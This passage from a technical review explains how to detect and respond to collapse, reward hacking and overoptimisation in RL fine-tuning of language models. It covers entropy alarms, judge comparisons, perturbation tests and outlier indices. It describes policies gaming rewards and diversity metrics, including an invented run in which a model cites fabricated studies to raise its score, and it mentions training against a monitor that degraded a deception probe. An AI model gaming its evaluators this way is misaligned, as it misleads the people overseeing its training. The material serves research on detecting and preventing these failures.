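This failure is both a collapse and a case of reward hacking, because behaviour narrowed while the agent exploited a badly chosen bonus. Token entropy fell beforehand, but it also fell in three runs that did not collapse:

- In one, entropy dropped to 0.095 while the agent was succeeding more often.
- In another, it dropped to 0.094 early in training, while the agent's predictions were getting worse instead of reaching the near-perfect accuracy seen in collapses.
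- In a third, it dropped to 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%.

The third case counts most against using an entropy alarm, since stopping the run at that point would have lost its largest improvement. Park and colleagues found that clipping can also lower entropy, whether or not the reward carries any information.

Wang therefore set the alarm to go off only once entropy has declined, prediction accuracy has reached 0.95 and the average episode has reached 95% of the maximum length. Wang chose the thresholds using four collapsed runs, then applied the rule once to 14 others. It caught all three collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps before they happened, and gave at most one false alarm in the other 11 runs. That alarm may not have been false, because the run looked healthy during training but did worse than its baseline in a fuller evaluation.

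Requiring several signals before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but can add misses. Suppose three signals each appear in 40% of healthy runs and 90% of failing ones. If they are independent, all three appear in only 6% of healthy runs, but in only 73% of failing ones. False alarms fall less when the signals tend to appear together, as they often do in RLHF. Length and perplexity changed in much the same way early in training in every run that Zheng and colleagues examined, including stable ones.

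### How much of the lead time is usable

Three detections out of three are encouraging but weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 29% to 100%, and the interval for the false-alarm rate reaches 41%. The three collapsed runs used the same task and model as some of the calibration runs, and differed from them mainly in group size or bonus weight. At least five later runs also collapsed, including two on a shopping task, but Wang never scored the rule on them. The rule also does not cover collapses in an 8-billion-parameter model trained with an extra loss, because its episodes never reached the maximum length.

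Wang measured lead time from the alarm to the start of a lasting period with almost no successes, but success had begun to decline before that. Where the paper gives both points, the decline began roughly 10 to 45 steps before success reached zero. Wang says the alarm came 15 to 30 steps before the decline began. That cannot be right for the run with a lead time of 13 steps, because its decline must have begun fewer than 13 steps after the alarm, or before it.

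The earlier date is the one that matters for an intervention, because nothing Wang tried rescued a run after the decline. Gradually removing the bonus worked if the removal finished during the early period of improvement, but not if it finished late. Switching off the division by the standard deviation from the start prevents collapse, but doing so in one collapsed run brought no recovery in 50 further steps. A warning 53 steps before total failure may therefore leave far fewer than 53 steps to act.

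Little of this rule transfers directly to RLHF. The condition on prediction accuracy works because Wang knew which bonus the agents were exploiting, and a team using a learned reward model usually doesn't know the exploit in advance. PPO with a value model did not collapse under the same bonus, so these lead times may not hold even for another algorithm on the same task. The method of testing an alarm does carry over, with thresholds set on some runs and kept fixed when scoring others.

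### Low entropy before training starts

A team could also look for problems before reinforcement learning begins. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter coding model for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through its supervised data. They then trained each version with GRPO for 400 steps on three random seeds, using unit tests as the reward.

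More supervised training made the starting model slightly better at solving problems on the first attempt but lowered its entropy from 0.227 to 0.120 nats. It also worsened the results of reinforcement learning, where the best chance of solving a problem within ten attempts fell from 81% with the least supervised training to 48% with the most. Across the 15 runs, initial entropy had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this chance.

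The first-attempt score before reinforcement learning was a slightly stronger predictor than entropy, with a correlation of −0.75 in the opposite direction. Both measures changed with the amount of supervised training, so entropy's correlation may partly reflect that training. The study also measured entropy only at the point where the answer begins, which gives little information about variety later in a program.

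Aphale and Liu propose two checks. The first flags a model whose entropy is below 0.18 nats before reinforcement learning. The second flags a run that has lost more than half its entropy between steps 10 and 150, using the lowest value among five test prompts. The table shows data from the seed they used to set these thresholds, except that the final results are averaged over all three seeds.

| Passes through the supervised data | Entropy before RL (nats) | Entropy lost by step 150 | Flagged by | Best score within ten attempts |
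|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.249 | 24% | Neither | 81% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 44% | First check | 75% |
| 2.9 | 0.137 | 56% | Both | 67% |
| 3.8 | 0.192 | 28% | Neither | 61% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 64% | Both | 48% |

Both checks miss the second-worst version. The first would have caught it using the entropy averaged over three seeds, which is 0.171, but a team with a single run would not have that average.

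The second check also comes late. In the worst version, the score within ten attempts peaked at 53% at step 50 and had fallen to 18% by step 200. The check comes 100 steps after the peak, at step 150. Stopping there would still save 62.5% of the planned training, so the check has some value for limiting waste, but not as an early warning.

Raising entropy artificially did not help. Aphale and Liu retrained the worst version with label smoothing, which spreads some probability over every token in the vocabulary. During reinforcement learning, it then solved at most 21% of problems within ten attempts, although it had solved 60% on the first attempt beforehand. The size of the drop suggests that something else also went wrong, so the result is weak evidence about entropy in general. It does show that higher entropy does not necessarily mean training is going better.

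All four versions of a second model, which has 6.7 billion parameters, had average entropies above the threshold and improved slightly. This fits the first check, though one version exceeded the threshold by only 0.005 nats.

The paper attributes the failures to groups with identical rewards, which give GRPO no learning signal. At the worst point, with only 2% of answers correct, about 85% of groups would have had identical rewards. Such ties are rare with a learned reward model, so RLHF would not stall for this reason.

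### Forecasting collapse is not forecasting overoptimisation

Results about collapse may not apply to overoptimisation, since either can occur without the other. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a field guide based mainly on small training runs with verifiable rewards, treats the two as different faults. When the reward rises but evaluation scores fall, Verma advises looking first at the components of the reward and at the model's behaviour. When entropy collapses and then shoots up, he or she advises looking at entropy, reward spread and length. In one run the guide mentions, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

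Abahana's is the only study with forecasts that uses a learned reward model and scores from judges outside training. It supports the modest claim that, within one set of runs, some reward hacking on single prompts can be predicted from the previous checkpoint, but it does not support using falling diversity as an alarm. Wang's agent study supports forecasting a collapse caused by a known flaw in the reward, and Aphale and Liu's supports using low entropy to identify models that will learn badly from unit tests. Neither of these two studies had a policy whose score from a learned reward model rose while its gold reward fell.

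None of these studies reports both per-prompt diversity and gold reward throughout an RLHF run, which is needed to determine the lead time of a diversity alarm. Abahana's stored runs come closest, since they include judge scores and texts from many checkpoints. Gao and colleagues' method, which uses a large reward model in place of human judges, would make it practical to compute gold scores at every checkpoint. With 16 responses to each of 100 prompts at 20 checkpoints, one run would require 32,000 responses, which could be used to measure both diversity and gold reward.

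The test would be expensive mainly because it would need many runs. Even if an alarm caught ten out of ten failures, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would extend down to 69%, and measuring false alarms would take a similar number of healthy runs. The runs would also have to include both stock phrases, which a diversity monitor can catch more easily, and exploits that take many forms, such as the invented products in the tax answer.

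## Checking an alarm and responding to it

In Abahana's forecasts of reward hacking, five out of six alarms were false. An alarm is therefore a reason to inspect the run, but only sometimes a reason to stop it. Comparing the diversity score with the proxy reward and a held-out judge's score narrows down the cause, which matters because restoring diversity does not fix a faulty reward.

### Three signals together

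| Diversity | Proxy reward | Held-out judge | Likely state | What to inspect next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Up | Up | Ordinary narrowing | Diversity among acceptable responses, on prompts with many good answers |
| Down | Up or flat | Flat | Narrowing without benefit | Entropy, clipping counts and groups of near-identical responses |
| Down | Up | Down | Overoptimisation with collapse | The commonest phrases and openings, and the reward once they are removed |
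| Steady or up | Up | Down | Hacking without collapse | Responses whose proxy reward rose most while the judge's score fell |
| Up or down | Down | Down | General breakdown | Raw text, KL divergence, learning rate and recent software changes |

"Up" and "down" here mean changes since the checkpoint with the best judge score so far. An invented run shows why measuring them from the reference model works less well. The policy in this run answers questions about household problems, and its judge score is the percentage of comparisons it wins against the reference model. Changes of up to 0.03 in diversity and up to 2 points in win rate count as noise.

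| Step | SBERT distance | Proxy reward | Judge's win rate | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.0 | 50% | Start |
| 200 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 61% | Ordinary narrowing |
| 400 | 0.26 | 1.9 | 56% | Hacking without collapse |
| 600 | 0.14 | 2.6 | 45% | Overoptimisation with collapse |
| 800 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 20% | General breakdown |

At step 200, the team finds that the acceptable answers still recommend a normal range of solutions. The answers that have disappeared were mostly rambling ones, so the team continues training.

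Compared with the reference model, step 400 looks just as healthy, since diversity is lower but both scores are higher. Compared with step 200, the judge's win rate has dropped by 5 points while diversity has barely changed. The team sorts the answers by the gap between proxy reward and judge score and finds that many cite scientific studies that do not exist. The made-up studies differ from answer to answer, so a diversity alarm does not go off.

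By step 600, nearly every answer cites a study and ends with the same reassurance. The diversity alarm goes off only then, 400 steps after the best checkpoint. At step 800, the policy produces fragments of text with little in common, so diversity is higher than at the start, and a team that watched only diversity would think the run had recovered.

### Reading samples and asking a second judge

The table applies only if the held-out judge is right. If both the judge and the reward model score responses with invented studies highly, step 400 will look like ordinary narrowing. An alarm therefore needs at least one check that does not depend on that judge.

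Reading responses is the simplest check. If 10% of responses contain an exploit, a random sample of 30 will include at least one example 96% of the time. At 2%, the chance is only 45%, so it also helps to read the responses with the largest gap between proxy reward and judge score. This sample is biased, so it can't show how common the exploit is. Mixing in unlabelled responses from an earlier checkpoint makes readers less likely to find a problem just because they expect one.

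A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose one alarm in six is correct, and the second judge confirms 80% of real problems and 10% of false alarms. Confirmation then multiplies the odds of a real problem by eight, from 1:5 to 8:5, which raises the probability from 17% to 62%. If the second judge shares some of the first one's weaknesses and confirms 40% of false alarms, the probability rises only to 29%. Two judges from the same model family, or two prompts to the same model, may share weaknesses in this way.

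### Perturbing the evaluator's inputs

A perturbation test changes one feature of a response and scores the response again. It needs two kinds of edit:

- Edits to form leave the substance alone, for example by adding filler, changing the layout or removing a decorative citation.
- Edits to content damage the substance and leave the form alone, for example by replacing correct advice with wrong advice of the same length.

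A good evaluator's score should change little after the first kind of edit and fall after the second. The test does not need a gold score because it compares each edited response's score with that of the original.

In the hypothetical run, the team takes 50 answers from step 400. Removing the citation to a fabricated study lowers the proxy reward by 0.8 on average, while replacing the correct advice with wrong advice lowers it by 0.1. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of each average is 0.07. The reward model clearly scores answers higher for the citation, but the evidence that it scores them lower for wrong advice is weak.

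The same edits are worth running through the held-out judge, and on responses from both the reference model and the current policy, because a reward model may handle ordinary text well but fail on text it never saw in training. The edits need checking too, since removing a real citation makes an answer worse and should lower its score. The test covers only the features someone thought to edit, so reading samples should come first.

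### Outliers in the reward model's latent space

Before a reward model produces a score, it turns each response into a list of numbers, a point in its *latent space*. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used these points to look for overoptimisation. They trained their reward model with an *information bottleneck*, a training term that penalises the model for keeping information about a response that doesn't help predict human preferences. They found that overoptimised responses tended to lie far from the supervised model's responses in this space.

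Their *cluster separation index* (CSI) measures this in three steps:

1. Group the policy's responses into clusters in the latent space, and find the centre of each cluster.
2. Measure the Euclidean (straight-line) distance d from each centre to the nearest response from the supervised model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in its cluster, and add up the results:

CSI = Σ |Cᵢ| · dᵢ

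Suppose 90 responses form a cluster whose centre is 0.5 from the nearest supervised response, and another 10 form a cluster whose centre is 8 away. The CSI is (90 × 0.5) + (10 × 8) = 125, and the small cluster accounts for 80 of that. The index also grows with the number of responses, so checkpoints can be compared only if each is measured on the same number.

In a run on helpfulness prompts with a standard reward model, the CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It stayed much lower with InfoRM as the reward model. The index measures outliers, and it jumped when they appeared. Miao and colleagues call this timely detection, but they do not report how much warning this gives before quality falls, and they acknowledge some delay. The link between outliers and overoptimisation was also weak in reward models without the bottleneck. A team with an ordinary reward model can use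 the index only if it trains a second reward model, of the InfoRM type, for monitoring.

A later version replaces the CSI. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the supervised responses vary in each direction:

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here, s is the response's position, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the supervised responses. Suppose those responses have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.5 along another. A response 3 units from the mean is 0.3 standard deviations away along the first axis but 6 along the second. The Euclidean distance is 3 in both cases. When Miao and colleagues compared the measures on one model and dataset, only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from normal ones, which is evidence against the older index.

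If the supervised responses follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so each response gets a p-value. The *Mahalanobis outlier probability* (MOP) is the share of responses with a p-value below a cut-off such as 0.01. At that cut-off, an unchanged policy should have a MOP of about 1%, or 16 responses in 1,600. The researchers first discard supervised responses far from the centre to make the distribution look more normal. This can make the estimated spread too small, which causes too many ordinary responses to be flagged, so a team should measure the false-alarm rate on fresh samples from the supervised model.

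In tests on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply under standard reward models. This evidence is broader than the evidence for the CSI. But GPT-4 labeled the hacked responses, looking for excessive caution, missed intentions and wordy or repetitive text, so the results provide little evidence about other exploits, such as invented studies.

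Neither index measures diversity, so a policy that gave the same ordinary answer every time could have a CSI near zero and no outliers. The indices would miss such a collapse, but they might detect the varied exploit at step 400, which makes them useful alongside a diversity monitor.

### Stopping at an earlier checkpoint

If the judge's score has fallen and the checks confirm it, the easiest response is to use an earlier checkpoint. In the invented run, this would be the one at step 200, or one near it if the team saved more. The team can do this without knowing what the exploit was. Miao and colleagues also describe an automatic stopping rule based on the CSI, which would let a team stop without waiting for a judge's score.

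The highest-scoring checkpoint is probably a little worse than it looks. If five checkpoints are equally good and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Rescoring the top two or three on new prompts removes most of this bias. Gold reward is usually flat around its peak, so if the judge's scores don't distinguish several checkpoints, the team can choose the one with the most varied outputs.

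If the team returns to an earlier checkpoint and continues training with the same reward model, the same exploit is likely to reappear. Further training needs a better reward model, for instance one retrained on human comparisons that include responses with the invented studies. The team can use the confirmed alarm to choose which responses people should compare.

### Rollback with a stronger entropy bonus

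Falling diversity can also mean that training has stopped exploring before it has learned what it could. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, met this problem in a 9-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and inspects images. Its entropy dropped sharply and its scores stopped improving. They do not treat every fall in entropy as a fault, because a policy should become more certain as it learns. Their rule goes off only when two conditions hold over several consecutive checks:

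H̄(u − w) − H̄(u) ≥ δ_H  and  |ā(u) − ā(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

H̄ is average entropy, ā is the average score for the final answer, u is the current update and w is the window length. Entropy must have fallen by at least δ_H while the score has changed by no more than δ_a. The score excludes bonuses and penalties for behaviour, such as repeated searches, so these cannot hide a plateau.

When the alarm goes off, the trainer restores the policy and optimiser state from before the collapse, sets the entropy bonus weight to 0.005, and lowers the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. In the reported run, training resumed from step 20. Entropy eventually recovered, KL divergence grew more slowly, and by step 25 the agent scored higher in validation than it had in the original continuation from step 20.

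This result is encouraging, but Tai and colleagues changed the entropy bonus and the learning rate together, so we can't tell from the run which change helped. The validation score at step 25 was 42.3% with up to 75 rounds of tool use, compared with 35.7% on the same benchmark with a limit of 50. If the original continuation had the lower limit, some of the gain may have come from the extra rounds.

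The study based its reward mainly on a language model's comparison of each final answer with a known correct one, and it used no learned model of human preferences. The rule still applies in RLHF to stalled exploration, the second row of the decision table. It would miss overoptimisation, because it requires a flat reward and during overoptimisation the proxy reward is still rising. Using a held-out judge's score instead of the proxy would not fix this, because a score that clearly falls is not flat either. More exploration would also be the wrong remedy for overoptimisation, since it gives the policy more chances to find exploits.

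An entropy bonus has another cost. With a bonus of weight α added to a KL penalty of weight β, the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(α + β)) · exp( r(y)/(α + β) )

If the two weights are equal, the exponent on the reference probability is one half, so a sensible response that was 100 times as likely as a clumsy one with the same reward becomes only 10 times as likely. The bonus makes all kinds of unlikely text more likely, so the intervention has worked only if the judge's score recovers along with entropy.

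### A stronger KL penalty

Raising the KL penalty is the most familiar response to overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found that it did not measurably increase gold reward at a given KL distance. Miao and colleagues found that a moderate penalty made training more stable in simulated RLHF with a quarter of the preference labels deliberately wrong. Penalty weights above 0.001 lowered the final gold reward, though that threshold is specific to their reward scale.

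Experiments by Miao and colleagues in 2025 suggest that the benefit also depends on the prompts. GPT-4 compared policies trained with InfoRM against policies trained with a standard reward model, with and without a KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the InfoRM policy won.

| Starting model | Helpfulness prompts, no penalty → penalty | Harmlessness prompts, no penalty → penalty |
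|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 58.5% → 64.4% | 63.6% → 34.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 40.5% → 63.1% | 69.2% → 25.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.5% → 70.5% | 68.6% → 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1% → 62.1% | 69.7% → 29.7% |

On harmlessness prompts, where reward hacking was more common, the penalty greatly improved the standard policy for all four models. On helpfulness prompts, it helped two models and hurt the other two. These comparisons are indirect because the policies with and without the penalty were not tested against each other, but the results are still a reason to check each task group before and after changing the penalty.

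The same researchers also tried penalising a response's Mahalanobis distance instead of KL divergence, with InfoRM as the reward model in both cases. GPT-4 preferred the responses produced with the new penalty for all four models, by a wide margin on helpfulness prompts (51–62% wins and 13–17% losses) and a narrow one on harmlessness prompts. They attribute this to more room for diverse responses, but they did not measure diversity. Training on the distance also makes MOP less useful as a check, because a low MOP is then partly what the model was trained to produce.

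### Why the penalty seems to preserve diversity in one study and reduce it in another

*SuperHF* reports that a KL penalty made outputs much less similar but reduced reward somewhat. Kirk and colleagues, however, found that raising the penalty weight lowered per-prompt diversity. A team therefore can't assume that raising the penalty will restore variety.

The two findings can both be true because they come from different measurements. The METEOR similarity in *SuperHF* compares responses to different prompts, so it falls when a penalty removes a stock phrase from every response. Per-prompt diversity can fall at the same time if the responses to each prompt become more alike.

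The penalties also differ. Kirk and colleagues used the usual KL(π ‖ π_ref), while the loss in *SuperHF* contains KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the two distributions swapped. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, and compare two policies:

| Policy | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each answer half the time | 0.22 nats | 0.19 nats |
| Always gives the likelier answer | 0.22 nats | Infinite |

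The usual KL penalty is the same for a complete collapse as for an even split. If its two arguments are swapped, the penalty becomes infinite when the trained model never produces an answer that the reference model gives.

*SuperHF* also replaces reinforcement learning with imitation. It samples a batch of responses, keeps those with the highest reward and trains the policy on them. If p̃ is the distribution of the responses it keeps, the loss is

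KL(p̃ ‖ π) + β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

and for a given p̃ its minimum is a mixture:

π = ( p̃ + β π_ref ) / (1 + β)

At β = 0.1, every response keeps at least an eleventh of its reference probability, however low its reward. Under the usual RLHF objective, if a response's reward is 10β below the best, its probability relative to the best response falls by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The one-eleventh minimum explains much of why the penalty in *SuperHF* preserved variety.

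It does not explain why a stronger penalty would reduce per-prompt diversity. At the optimum, raising β moves the policy back towards the reference model, which was the more varied of the two in Kirk and colleagues' main comparison. The cause is more likely to be how the policy changes during training. A policy can reduce its penalty by moving towards text to which the reference model assigns high probability, and early in a run this may happen faster than the penalty restores the rarer answers. This is a guess, and no experiment described here isolates this effect.

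A trend in the wrong direction could also be due to chance. Across the hyperparameter sweeps in *SuperHF*, 37% of the PPO runs diverged and only 15% increased their reward. When training is that unstable, one run at each penalty weight could easily produce such a trend.

Settling how the KL penalty affects diversity would take runs with both directions of KL, several penalty weights (β) and at least a few random seeds, with diversity measured per prompt and across prompts. The comparison should use checkpoints with similar judge scores, since a policy trained with a strong penalty may just be at an earlier stage of training. Until someone does this, a short pilot run is safer than assuming that a larger β will restore diversity.

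### Rewarding diversity directly

A more direct approach adds diversity to the reward. The trainer samples several responses to a prompt and gives each one a bonus for being different from the others:

r′(yᵢ) = r(yᵢ) + λ · average distance from yᵢ to the other responses

If the weight λ is too large, a bad answer can earn the highest total just by being different from the others. Suppose three good answers each earn a reward of 0.9 and are 0.1 apart, while a fourth is gibberish that earns 0.2 and is 0.9 from each of them. The average distance to the other three is 0.37 for a good answer and 0.90 for the gibberish, so the gibberish earns the highest total once λ exceeds about 1.3.

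Giving the bonus only to responses above a quality standard prevents this failure. But the trainer usually has to use the reward model to judge quality, so an exploit that raises the proxy reward will also qualify for the bonus. The bonus then favours exploits that take many forms, so it could make the invented studies in the example more common and more varied.

A bonus can also increase the kind of diversity it measures while other kinds remain collapsed. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that developers have mostly tested methods for preserving diversity with lexical and embedding-based metrics. The paper examined two deeper patterns in creative writing, a story's emotional arc (how its mood rises and falls) and its type of opening. Both collapsed even in a language model trained with diversity-preserving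 techniques. The paper tentatively attributes this to training that exploits and amplifies preferences that are only implicit in the reward.

The formula for the optimum shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward model scores stories that end in reconciliation 0.2 higher than equally good stories that end in loss, and β is 0.1. The penalised optimum then multiplies the odds of reconciliation by e², or about 7.4. Adding a bonus for varied wording doesn't change this factor if both kinds of story earn the same bonus, because the bonus cancels out of the ratio. The policy can earn the whole bonus by keeping the same plot and changing the setting, for example from a lighthouse to a bakery.

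The policy can game other metrics too. Synonyms raise distinct-n, changes of subject raise embedding distance, and contradictions raise NLI diversity. If a model judge groups stories by genre, a few genre labels in the opening lines can be enough to raise the diversity score. Combining several metrics prevents some of this gaming, but outputs can still become less diverse in any respect that none of the metrics measures.

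### Keeping one metric out of training

A team that rewards diversity should keep at least one diversity metric out of the reward, and that metric should differ in kind from those used in training. If the diversity bonus uses one sentence encoder, a second encoder will probably share many of its errors, but a judge that groups stories by emotional arc may catch what both miss. For advice, the held-out metric could count the different recommendations among 16 answers to the same question.

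A metric may become unreliable even if it is left out of the reward. In preliminary experiments, *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found that training against a language-model monitor sometimes made a separate deception probe less accurate. The same could happen to a diversity metric if the policy learns a shortcut that works on both the measure used in training and similar ones.

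A held-out diversity metric also becomes less reliable when a team uses it repeatedly to make choices. If the team tries 20 values of λ and keeps the one with the best held-out diversity, it selects for that metric's errors even though the policy was never trained on the metric. The team can use a second metric for such choices and save the held-out one for confirming alarms and evaluating the final checkpoint. If the metric used in training rises but the held-out one does not, the policy may have learned only to look varied, so the next step is to read the samples.
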